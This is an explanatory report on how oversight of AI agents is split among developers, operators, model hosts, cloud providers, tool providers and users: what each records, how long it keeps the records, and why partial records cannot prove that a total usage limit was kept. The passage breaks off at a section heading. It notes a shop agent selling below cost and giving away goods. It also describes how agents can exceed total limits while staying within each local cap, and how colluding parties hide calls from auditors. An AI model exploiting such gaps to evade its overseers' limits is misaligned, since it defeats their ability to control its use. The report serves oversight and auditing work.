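# Divided oversight of AI agents across developers, operators, cloud providers and users

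## The parties that run an AI agent and the usage limits they set

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Someone might ask it to book a trip, repair a program or keep a shop in stock. The agent works out what to do, then searches, writes files, sends messages and sometimes spends money until it finishes or something stops it. Experts have not agreed on an exact definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the features that agents usually share, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that also powers chatbots.

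Several companies usually supply the parts of one agent. One trains the model, another may run it, a third writes the software around it, and others own the websites and payment systems the agent uses. Each can monitor and limit its own part. This divided oversight becomes a practical problem when someone wants to measure or cap the agent's total consumption.

### One task, several companies

Suppose a woman in Vienna wants a return flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros and types her request into a travel app. She is the **user**, the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. The app belongs to the **operator**, the organisation that builds or configures the agent, runs it and holds the accounts it uses. The operator's software adds standing instructions and a list of the outside services the agent may call to her request, then sends the whole text to a **model host**, the party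 that answers the agent's calls to the model.

The host runs the model and sends back more text, which may contain an instruction to search for flights on a certain date. The operator's software reads the instruction and passes it to a **tool provider**, the owner of an outside service, here a booking site. The site returns a list of fares, and the software adds it to the text so far and calls the model again. This loop can run dozens of times before the software sends a payment order and tells the user she has a ticket.

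The **developer**, the company that trained the model, need not take part in the booking and may have finished its work months earlier. A **cloud provider** supplies the computers, and the operator's software and the model may run on different providers' computers.

The names for these roles date from around 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three main parties (model developer, system deployer and user) and also mentions the compute provider and outside third parties. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the compute provider and the tool provider separately. Both papers use "deployer" broadly. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a deployer may serve a finished agent or only a model that users then build into an agent. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI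 runs the model and a separate firm builds the app, and the two share the role of deployer.

The breadth of the term "deployer" makes usage harder to count, because a company that answers calls to a model and a company that runs the agent hold different accounts. The European Union's AI Act complicates the term further. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, so a firm that buys a ready-made agent for its staff is a deployer in law but a user in the older papers. The terms "operator" and "model host" avoid this conflict. IMDA's official guidance has also moved towards finer roles, and its May 2026 revision separated the providers of agent platforms from the providers of systems and apps.

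### How companies combine and share the roles

One company can fill nearly all the roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, provides models and operates a chatbot, and notes that some cloud providers also train models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users. Its account of that agent shows that combining roles lets OpenAI control both the model and the surrounding software and see the setting in which the agent works.

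Most of the agents in the survey have no such arrangement. Apart from the leading AI laboratories and the Chinese developers, the companies rely mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among several companies' models. Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software firm HubSpot, runs only on OpenAI models, and HubSpot's customers fill in templates to set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business customer, and neither fully controls or can see what the other contributes.

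Companies can also share a single role, such as hosting. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, runs a programming assistant named Copilot. GitHub's page on model hosting lists three hosts for the Claude models in Copilot: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic. OpenAI's models run partly at OpenAI and partly on GitHub's share of Microsoft's cloud. Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so GitHub and Microsoft can host it themselves. They send none of the customers' prompts or responses to Moonshot.

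A business application can involve even more parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial firm with two cooperating agents, one that analyses sensitive employee data and one that fetches supporting documents. The firm writes the control software and adapts an outside company's model with its own add-on. The agents also call a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations, and everything runs on rented machines. The paper says such components are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view from a legal perspective, saying that several deployers may work in sequence or in parallel and that no single actor has a complete picture of how the whole system works.

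When one company holds all the roles, this gap narrows but doesn't close. Even OpenAI has limited control over the outside sites that ChatGPT Agent visits. Users can also widen the gap again. Chan and colleagues point out that a user may combine systems from different deployers into one agent, and each system may look too small by itself to deserve attention.

### Tokens, accounts, sessions and sub-agents

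Model hosts measure text in **tokens**, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. They count both what the model reads and what it writes, and for an agent, most of the tokens are ones the model reads. Suppose an agent's software sends the whole text again at every step. If the opening text has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the twentieth call contains 21,000 tokens, but the model has read 230,000 across all twenty calls. A user who sees only a short answer at the end has little idea how many tokens the agent used.

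An **account** is a customer's ongoing arrangement with a provider, consisting of a name, a means of payment, and the secret keys that software uses to identify itself. Providers bill by account. Accounts seldom match agents one to one, because an account may serve hundreds of agents and an agent may use accounts with several providers.

A **session** is one run of an agent, from when the user starts it until it finishes or somebody ends it. A usage limit for each session resets when a new one starts, and a user can start another agent for the same purpose, with the same inputs and stored memory. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that investigators will sometimes have to combine the logs of two agents when one effectively continues the other.

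A **sub-agent** is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In a common design, which IMDA calls the supervisor pattern, one agent coordinates several specialists and calls each as if it were a tool. An agent can also call copies of itself. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, and that stopping an agent might mean stopping its sub-agents too. How hard sub-agents are to detect depends on where they run. An operator can count the specialists that its own software starts. But if the booking site answers a request with its own agent, the operator may receive a list of fares and never learn that a second agent produced it.

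### What a limit counts, and who sets it

Limits on agents come in several units. A token limit restricts how much text the model processes. A spending limit may cover the bill for the model, the agent's purchases, or both, and people who set budgets do not always say which. Cloud providers can restrict computing time, which is the number of hours a customer may use a machine. Operators and tool providers can restrict the number of actions, such as searches, messages or payments. A user may also fix how many items the agent is to produce or obtain, such as 200 invitations or 40 crates of lemonade.

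An AI agent's usage in one unit, such as tokens, is a poor guide to its usage in another, such as dollars, as a trial with a vending machine showed. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Both versions could have stayed within a token cap and still lost money through their prices and gifts.

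The parties set limits for different reasons. A user wants to keep to a budget, and an operator wants to avoid a runaway bill. A model host uses rate limits, which cap usage per minute or per day, to divide scarce machines among its customers. GitHub (2025) announced higher rate limits for two Claude models because it had added Google Cloud and Anthropic as hosts, so the old limits evidently had more to do with capacity than with what the agents might do.

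Safety is another reason for usage limits, since an agent with large resources does more damage when it fails. Chan and colleagues suggest that monitors could flag large transactions, heavy use of computing and large numbers of sub-agents. The agent could then pause until the deployer has checked that the user approves, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent works alone but needs a person's approval for any payment above a set amount. Because this limit applies to each payment separately, ten payments just below it would pass without approval unless somebody also checks the total.

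Most of these ceilings are **local caps**, which a single provider enforces on the usage it sees. A **total limit** is a ceiling on an agent's combined usage across all accounts and providers. An agent can exceed a total limit while staying within every local cap. For example, suppose an operator wants its agent to use less than 10 million tokens a month and has accounts with two hosts, each with a cap of 6 million. The agent could use 12 million tokens even if both hosts enforce their caps correctly.

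### Stopping, recording and proving

A party can enforce a usage limit on an agent without keeping a history that anyone could inspect later. It needs only a running count and the power to refuse the next call. Chan and colleagues compare this with a messaging service that immediately deletes harmful messages but doesn't log the chat. They note that some cloud providers already offered language models without logging while still checking for abuse in real time.

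Agents also differ in how easily people can stop them manually. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed. Four others act autonomously but had no documented stop control. Some business platforms only allow stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment. The survey relies on public documents, so undocumented controls may exist.

Recording means keeping an account of what the agent used, whether or not any limit applies. A monthly invoice, for example, records spending but arrives too late to prevent it. IMDA therefore lists controls and logging as separate components of an agent. Users often see little of the record. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions, but twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users once they had reached a rate limit.

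Proving is harder than either, because it means convincing a customer, an insurer, a court or a regulator, none of whom has reason to take the operator's word. They need grounds to believe that nobody altered the records and that none are missing. Technical work so far has done more to protect records from alteration than to ensure they are complete. Bodea and colleagues built a system, Omega, that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy before it happens, then writes the action and the decision to a log that reveals later changes. An auditor can verify afterwards what the agent did inside Omega, but the log doesn't record usage outside it.

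Digital signatures have a similar limit. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can check against a published key that a request came from that agent. It was the only one of the 30 agents to do so, and Staufer and colleagues observe that without signatures it is much harder to prove what an agent did. But a valid signature on one request does not show how many other requests the agent sent elsewhere.

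Proving that an agent kept to a local cap is fairly simple in principle. The host that enforces the cap counts everything it covers and can vouch for that count, so an outsider has to trust only one company. Proving that an agent kept to a total limit requires somebody to know every account and provider the agent used and to have figures from all of them. Financial regulators have faced a version of this task. Chan and colleagues mention that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. It is an open question which party, if any, can do the same for AI agents and show an outsider that an agent kept to a total limit when its usage is scattered among a developer, an operator, several hosts and clouds, and tool providers who may never have heard of one another.

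## What developers, cloud providers, operators and users each record

The companies behind an agent keep records mainly to send bills, catch misuse and fix faults. These purposes determine what each company counts, which account it assigns the count to and when it deletes the details. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed documentation of their records, as does Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider that sells access to both companies' models. Anthropic and AWS changed their terms in mid-2026, so older descriptions may be out of date.

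A record of a call to a model consists of usage data and text. The usage data are the number of tokens used, the time of the call and the account that made it. The text is the prompt and the response. A host may keep the usage data far longer than the text. OpenAI's customers can look up their usage for the past year, but OpenAI normally deletes the text within 30 days.

### Token counts at the developer

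When a developer hosts its own model, an operator's software connects to it through an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses on the developer's servers that accept requests from other programs. Each request includes one of the operator's secret keys, and the developer counts the tokens used toward that operator's account.

The unit OpenAI uses to measure usage depends on the service. According to *Usage*, the reference page for its reporting interface, OpenAI counts text in tokens, spoken output in characters, transcribed recordings in seconds and stored files in bytes. It counts web searches and code-running sessions individually. Customers can break down most of these figures by API key, person or project (a subdivision of the customer's organisation), but they can break down code-running sessions and stored files only by project. The people listed are members of the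 customer's own organisation, so someone who books a flight through a customer's travel app would not appear.

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes two reports. One counts tokens by the minute, hour or day, and the customer can split the counts by key, model or workspace, which is Anthropic's equivalent of a project. The other gives daily costs in dollars, split by workspace but not by key. Charges for running code appear only in the cost report, while work under the Priority Tier, a plan for buying dedicated capacity, appears only in the token report. Requests typed into Anthropic's own testing page belong to no key. Even a customer that uses no other developer has to read both reports to see its whole consumption.

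Both developers also separate cached tokens from fresh ones. Agents resend so much text that hosts offer to store the processed version for a while and reuse it, which lowers the cost.

Only some people in the customer's organisation can read these figures. According to OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*, only the organisation's owners and people with a special permission can view its dashboard. Anthropic requires a key that only administrators can create, and people with individual accounts cannot use its reporting interface. OpenAI's dashboard goes back one calendar year, and customers must ask support staff for older figures.

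Both companies record usage by account and key, and an agent may share both with other agents. Suppose the travel app uses one OpenAI key for all its customers, and their agents consume 40 million tokens in a day. OpenAI can confirm that total, but it doesn't show how many tokens were used for one woman's flight to Lisbon. OpenAI warns of this problem where several applications share a key, and advises customers to compare the dashboard with each application's own logs. The operator could get a finer breakdown by giving every agent its own key. If it had several OpenAI organisations, it would still have to combine their figures itself, because the dashboard treats each one separately.

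The operator also receives a token count with each response and can enforce a running limit by adding up these counts while the agent works. But it can't verify much of the count from the response itself, because the model may produce reasoning tokens that add to usage but don't appear in the answer. If the connection breaks while a response is arriving, the operator may never receive the count, even though the model may have already used thousands of tokens.

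### How long hosts keep prompts and responses

A count of 40 million tokens doesn't show what the agents were doing. Finding that out requires the text, which hosts usually keep only briefly. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that its abuse-detection logs may contain prompts and responses. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect people or its own services from harm.

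Anthropic's retention terms are less clear. In a June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its technical documentation, *API and data retention*, states that by default the company keeps no conversation text except for its most capable models. The settings menu labels 30-day retention as "standard", which fits the 30-day promise better. Either way, Anthropic doesn't keep the text of an ordinary call for more than 30 days. The main exception is text that its automated safety checks flag, which it may keep for up to two years.

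Agents often use features that need to store data, and how long the data is kept depends on the feature or product, even when the model is the same. If an agent runs code on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic may keep the data from that run for up to 30 days. If a customer runs its agent through Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the transcript remains until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps some of the records that companies can retrieve through its Compliance API for much longer. These include transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, which it stores for six years by default.

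Business customers can also arrange for **zero data retention**, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. OpenAI offers an arrangement of the same name to customers it approves. Anthropic sets up its version separately for each organisation, and it doesn't cover Managed Agents or data that outside websites and tools keep. Anthropic doesn't block most features that need storage, so a customer's software can still call them, and Anthropic keeps the data from those calls for as long as each feature's terms allow. According to its privacy pages, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated checks that look for harmful use. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it has a legal duty to report.

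Under zero retention, a host doesn't keep the text that agents process, but it still needs the token count for billing. It can therefore tell the operator how many tokens its agents used, but it can't help anyone find out later what the tokens were for.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has restricted this option for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires that the prompts and outputs of Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a check that examines each request alone can miss the pattern. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the stored text by default, but that a small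 group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated check flags it, and that a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic's API refuses requests to Fable 5 from any organisation that hasn't turned retention on.

Some business customers objected to the rule, and OpenAI soon offered an alternative. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had designed Private Safety Processing, a system to find misuse across several sessions without showing the prompts to OpenAI staff. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September.

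Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that month. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that it would eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention. The headline goes further than Anthropic's terms, which still require 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception for the customer (*Turn on data retention for a Workspace*).

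### What a developer cannot reconstruct from its API traffic

Even a developer that has the text of every call may not know which calls came from the same agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this problem. Anthropic had "no reliable way" to group requests into sessions for agents that customers had built on its public API, so its researchers analysed 998,481 random tool calls individually. They could tell that nearly half concerned software engineering, but they couldn't follow an agent from its first step to its last, and they couldn't have added up what a single task consumed.

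Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after its model sent an instruction. If Claude ordered a financial trade, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trade went through. It suspected that many apparent data thefts were really security tests, but couldn't confirm this from the traffic alone. A person might also have reviewed an agent's work later without Anthropic seeing it. In the study, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Claude judged this from the text around each call, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a person where there was none. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds.

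The researchers learned much more about Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product, so they could link its requests and follow whole sessions. For example, they measured how long the agent worked before it stopped. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They had no comparable figure for agents on the public API. Anthropic supplied the models in both cases, so the difference in what the researchers could measure came from who ran the software around the models.

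*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents to the accounts behind them. It assumes somewhat better records, with the host logging the input, output, time, account and session of each call. Anthropic's experience suggests that the session is the item hosts are most likely to lack, at least where outside operators run the agents. The proposal also requires hosts to keep text for a while, which they could not do under zero retention.

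Chocron and colleagues agree with Anthropic that a host sees only what crosses its API, which leaves out the agent's tools and its actions on other sites. The operator's software may also rewrite an outside text before sending it to the model, in which case the host's record would differ from what the website or sender wrote.

### Models that customers reach through a cloud provider

When a cloud provider hosts the model, the developer may not receive even the calls to it. AWS described such an arrangement in April 2026 for Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to many companies' models. A developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the model and the software that runs it into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and responses. Under these terms, an agent could run entirely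 on Anthropic's model without Anthropic learning what the agent read or wrote. AWS presumably tells developers its sales totals, since they have payments to settle, but those totals wouldn't identify one customer's agent.

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June changed this for Anthropic's most capable models. Bedrock customers can choose among several retention modes. In the "none" mode, AWS does not write requests and responses to lasting storage or share them with the developer. Fable 5 does not run in that mode and requires "provider_data_share" instead. According to AWS's announcement, this mode allows Bedrock to keep the customer's data and share it with developers as they require. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accept no other mode. Earlier Claude models stayed on their old terms.

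Accounts differ on where the text goes next. InfoQ wrote that Bedrock sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic says the stored text stays in AWS. Both could be partly right, for example if AWS stores everything and passes on only what Anthropic requests. Either way, customers have to permit sharing, so an operator using Fable 5 through Bedrock can no longer assume that Anthropic sees nothing.

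According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, how much AWS itself stores depends on the model. AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none. This rule doesn't apply to four of OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. If an agent switches between models during a task, AWS could store all its text from some steps and none from others.

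The cloud provider's name also doesn't reliably show who handles the data. AWS processes the data when customers use Claude through Bedrock, but in a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes it and applies its own retention rules. Anthropic describes the same division at Google Cloud, where customers can choose a version that Google manages or one that Anthropic manages. Anthropic may therefore hold the records of one operator that uses Claude on Google Cloud but not those of another. It also names itself as the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for selling access to models.

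A cloud provider records usage under the customer's cloud account. If it also rents out the computers that run the operator's software, it can count the hours of machine time but knows little about what the software does. When the software calls a model hosted elsewhere, the other host records the calls, and the cloud provider sees at most that some data left its network.

### What an operator can log

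The operator is best placed to see an agent's model calls and tool calls together, because both pass through its software. It can log every step next to the user's original request. The model host never stores some of this information. For example, when Claude uses a computer by looking at screenshots, the screenshots are stored in the operator's systems, not Anthropic's. The operator also controls how long to keep the notes that an agent saves with Anthropic's memory tool.

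Apart from any legal duties, each operator decides what to log and when to delete it. An operator may also use an outside monitoring firm. Anthropic lists five, including Datadog and Grafana, whose products can collect a customer's usage figures directly. It is also testing a feature that exports traces of an agent's work to a service the operator chooses, which then holds the data under its own rules. An investigator who wanted the full log might therefore have to ask a firm that plays no part in running the agent.

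Even an operator that logs carefully has a limited view. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, considers what an organisation can see and control when it uses someone else's model. In his example, which he makes clear is hypothetical, a national payments company uses an outside vendor's model to help sort disputed transactions. The model runs in a foreign company's cloud, under a contract that restricts where the data may be stored.

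Lim grades the payments company's access in four layers. Access to data is partial because the company controls its own transaction records but can't see what the vendor used to train the model. The company has no access to the model layer, since it can't inspect the weights or internal calculations, and the vendor may replace the model with a newer version. Access to infrastructure is partial because the contract restricts the storage location, but the vendor runs the machines and the company can't observe them independently. Access to interactions (prompts, responses and tool calls) is also partial. The company may be able to log these by contract and by routing them through its own checkpoint, called a gateway, but it can't obtain the model's internal traces.

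The infrastructure and interaction grades matter most for measuring consumption. The payments company can count the calls it sends, but it can't inspect the machines on which the vendor counts the tokens. The quality of its own logs depends on the contract it negotiated and the gateway it built. Lim considers this position "not an unusual" one for regulated firms that import AI. That is one author's judgement, not a survey result, but the documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS fits it well. All three give customers usage figures, which don't let customers inspect how the usage is counted.

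Operators also know little about what happens outside their own software. If the traveller has given a second app the same task, neither operator sees the other's calls.

### Open-weight models on the operator's own machines

An operator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines instead of using an outside host. Its calls to the model then stay within its own systems, so the developer receives no prompts or token counts and has no account for the operator. At most, the developer may know that someone downloaded the weights, and it will not know even that if the operator copied them from somewhere else.

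When an operator runs the model itself, its own log is the only record of the tokens. An operator that understates its use of a hosted model risks someone comparing its figures with the host's, but one that runs the model itself could leave calls out of the log and no other company would have a count to contradict it. If the operator rents the machines, the cloud provider can still confirm how many hours it used them. Converting hours into tokens takes guesswork, because a machine may sit idle or answer hundreds of requests at once. If the operator owns the machines, no cloud provider can make even that rough check.

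Many open-weight models nevertheless run on an outside host's servers. Chocron and colleagues mention two such hosts, OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which serve the models through APIs and have an account for every customer. GitHub and Microsoft can likewise count every call to Kimi K2.7 Code, the Moonshot model they host themselves.

The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose doesn't cover fully self-hosted agents, since there is no host to ask. They defend this choice by arguing that hosted models are the default for capable agents. Self-hosting takes money and engineering work, and the strongest models are easiest to reach through their developers' APIs. The paper cites two cases in which attackers also used hosted models. An espionage campaign against about thirty targets ran on Claude Code, and a lone attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican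 government bodies. These examples show that some serious misuse passes through hosts, but not what share of all agents run on hosted models. Incidents at a host are also the most likely to be discovered and published by a developer. The argument is weaker for simple, repetitive tasks, where a smaller open-weight model may be good enough.

### What users and tool providers see

Users tend to have the least detailed record. The woman who booked the flight to Lisbon has her request, her ticket and a charge on her card. The app may show her some of the steps, but the token counts are in the operator's account with the model host, so she could learn the total only if the operator chose to tell her.

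People who deal directly with a developer have more information and more control. A user with a consumer Claude plan can view past conversations and delete any of them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, so the user can erase part of the developer's record as well as her own. Some business accounts allow this too. Anthropic keeps transcripts of remote sessions in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, for six years unless the user deletes the session sooner.

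Companies can often see more about their employees' use of agents than the employees can. In a 2025 reference page for Claude Code, Anthropic showed a daily report that lists an employee's email address, number of sessions, estimated cost and the lines of code the agent added and removed. Only the organisation's administrators can request these reports. The reports cover only Claude Code, so they would understate the total use of an employee who also used a rival's programming agent.

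Operators can also send developers information about users. Anthropic lets operators send it profiles of their customers. These profiles contain no prompts or outputs, and Anthropic normally keeps them until the operator deletes them. Without such a profile or a name in the prompt, a model host may not know who is using a travel app, even if it knows the app well.

Tool providers count what they receive, such as searches, orders or payments. They can file these under the account the agent used, or under a network address if the agent didn't log in. Anthropic warns that when Claude fetches a web page, the site's owner may keep the page's address and other details of the request under its own policies. A zero-retention agreement with Anthropic doesn't bind the site's owner.

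A tool provider's records can show things that a model host's records can't. A stockbroker knows whether a trade went through, which Anthropic couldn't tell from its own traffic. But the broker doesn't know how many tokens the agent used to choose the trade, or whether it placed other trades elsewhere. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that monitors prices and, because of a faulty setting, overwhelms another company's API. That company has a record of every request, but the requests don't identify the model host or the operator's account there.

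The table below compares the parties' records. The periods are defaults or limits from the documents above, and many vary by product and contract.

| Party | What it records | Account or label | How long | Who can read it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Tokens, requests, some tool use, costs; text of calls | Customer's organisation, project or workspace, and key | OpenAI shows counts for one year and keeps text up to 30 days; Anthropic keeps text up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Customer's administrators (counts); at Anthropic, a few approved reviewers (stored text from its most capable models) | Which calls form one session; what happens after an instruction leaves; calls to other hosts |
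| Developer whose model runs on Bedrock | No prompts or responses for Claude models before Fable 5; possibly shared text for Fable 5 and later models of its class | AWS customer's account | Up to 30 days for Fable 5 | AWS and Anthropic describe the sharing differently | Nearly everything about agents on the older models |
| Cloud provider | Calls to the models it hosts; machine time | Cloud account | On Bedrock, from no storage of text to 30 days, depending on the model and mode | The customer; the developer as well if the customer permits sharing | The purpose of rented machine time; calls to models elsewhere |
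| Operator that uses a hosted model | Prompts, responses, tool calls, the host's token counts | Its own labels for agents, sessions and customers | Its own choice, apart from legal duties | Its staff and any monitoring firm it hires | The host's meter; the model's internal traces; the user's other agents |
| Operator that runs an open-weight model itself | The same, plus its own token counts and machine time | Its own labels | Its own choice, apart from legal duties | Its staff and any monitoring firm it hires | What happens inside outside tools; the user's other agents |
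| User | Request, result and payments; sometimes a chat history | Personal or company account | Chats on consumer Claude plans last until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days in Anthropic's storage | The user; in some company accounts, administrators too | Tokens and tool calls behind an operator's app |
| Tool provider | Requests, orders, payments | Its own customer account or a network address | Its own policy | Its staff | The model host, the operator's account there and the rest of the task |

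## Why partial records cannot confirm that a total limit was kept

Each party records only part of an agent's usage, so checking a total limit means combining several records. Adding them up gives the wrong total if some calls appear in two records and others in none. The example below uses invented figures to show how large the error can be.

### An agent that uses 115 million tokens under a limit of 100 million

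An operator promises a customer that its research agent will use no more than 100 million tokens a month. In March, the agent uses 45 million tokens through a developer's API and 40 million on a model that a cloud provider hosts. The customer, who is the user here, has also connected the agent to her own account with a third company's research assistant. The agent sends some of its questions to that assistant, which uses 30 million tokens to answer them. Altogether the agent has used 115 million tokens and broken the limit.

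The operator pays for the first two accounts, so it sees 85 million tokens. It receives the research assistant's answers but no token count. The user sees only the 30 million on her own bill. The table shows these partial views in millions of tokens.

| Party | Developer's API | Cloud-hosted model | User's own account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 45 | – | – | 45 |
| Cloud provider | – | 40 | – | 40 |
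| Operator | 45 | 40 | – | 85 |
| User | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Four views added | 90 | 80 | 30 | 200 |
| Actual usage | 45 | 40 | 30 | 115 |

Each of the four parties could honestly report that it saw less than 100 million. Their figures add up to 200 million, which overstates the total by 85 million because the operator's figure repeats the two hosts' figures. If the third company also reported its 30 million, the sum would rise to 230 million even though the agent had used no more.

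### What the four figures can establish

Suppose an auditor receives the figures 45, 40, 85 and 30 million without the table. She knows that every call appears in at least one party's record, but not which calls appear in more than one. The true total could be as low as 85 million, the operator's figure, if the operator recorded every call the others did. It could be as high as 200 million, the sum of all four figures, if no two parties recorded the same call.

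The same reasoning works for any number of views. If the views are v₁ to vₙ and the true total is T, then

max(v₁, …, vₙ) ≤ T ≤ v₁ + … + vₙ.

The auditor can confirm a breach if the largest view exceeds the limit, and compliance if the sum of the views is no greater than the limit. Here the limit of 100 million tokens falls between 85 million and 200 million, so she can't decide. She might also be unable to decide when an agent has obeyed its limit. If it used 60 million tokens at a single host, the host and the operator would each report 60 million, and the possible total would be anywhere from 60 million to 120 million.

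Knowing more about the overlap narrows the range. If the auditor learns that the operator's 85 million consists of exactly the calls the two hosts recorded, the total must lie between 85 and 115 million. She still can't determine the total without knowing whether the user's 30 million is separate from those calls.

If some calls are missing from every party's records, those records can't put an upper bound on the agent's total usage. The agent might have used another 5 million tokens or another 500 million. The lower bound still holds, so incomplete records can prove a breach if that bound exceeds the limit, but they can never prove that the agent stayed within it.

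Both bounds assume that the parties count correctly. A host that overstated its token count could make a compliant agent appear to have broken its limit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test for such misreporting. The test flagged a dishonest host after about 70 queries, but it requires a trusted third party with access to the host's model.

Four separate problems stand between the auditor and a single reliable total. Sub-agents and reselling make each of them worse.

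### Missing records

If the auditor in the example asked only the operator and the two hosts, their figures would agree, since 45 and 40 make 85. None of these records would show the other 30 million. Agreement shows that the parties recorded the same calls, but they could all have missed the same ones.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an auditor can find calls missing from a bill. Its system, TokenProv, covers agents that reach models through a broker, a company that resells access to several hosts. Whenever one party passes a call to another, both sign a record of the handover and keep a copy. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the host can send its copy to the auditor.

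This works only if a party with a copy of the record comes forward. When the operator's software and the broker hid a call together, the auditor accepted the result in all 500 trials because the evidence it received was consistent. It also accepted every result when the host joined them. When only the broker and the host hid a call, the auditor rejected all 500 attempts because the operator's software still had a signed record that contradicted theirs. The paper therefore limits its guarantees to the records that reach the auditor.

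Sub-agents, such as a booking site's own agent, make further calls that the operator and user may not know about. Whether these calls count towards the limit depends on how the parties define it, and they could disagree if the definition doesn't mention sub-agents. An operator that buys from a broker may also not know which hosting companies answered its calls, so an auditor wouldn't know whom to ask.

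### Double counting

The auditor could avoid the operator's duplicate figures by asking only the hosts. In the example, the developer, the cloud provider and the third company would report 45, 40 and 30 million, which add up to the correct 115 million. This works as long as each call appears in only one host's records.

Reselling breaks that condition. Suppose the 40 million tokens had gone through a broker that bought them from the developer. The broker would report 40 million, and the developer, if it knew that those calls also came from this agent, would report 85 million. Adding the third company's 30 million would give 155 million, counting the 40 million twice. Sub-agents create similar duplicates when a coordinating agent's log includes their tokens and each sub-agent also keeps its own log.

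Double counting can also conceal a missing record. For example, a host might issue receipts for two calls, one of 2 million tokens and one of 10 million, and a broker might list the smaller receipt twice and leave out the larger one. Both entries would have valid signatures and add up correctly to 4 million, but the agent would have used 12 million. Du and colleagues were mainly concerned with overcharging, where a dishonest broker would repeat the larger receipt, but repeating the smaller one can make an agent seem to have kept its limit.

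In tests of TokenProv, a simple system that only authenticated individual records accepted the first manipulated bill in all 100 rounds. TokenProv, which requires exactly one receipt for every call that a host is known to have accepted, rejected all 1,600 manipulated bills. A simpler comparison system that also matched calls with receipts rejected them all too. The matching therefore seems to have made the difference, and matching is possible only if the parties' records identify each call in the same way.

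### No shared key

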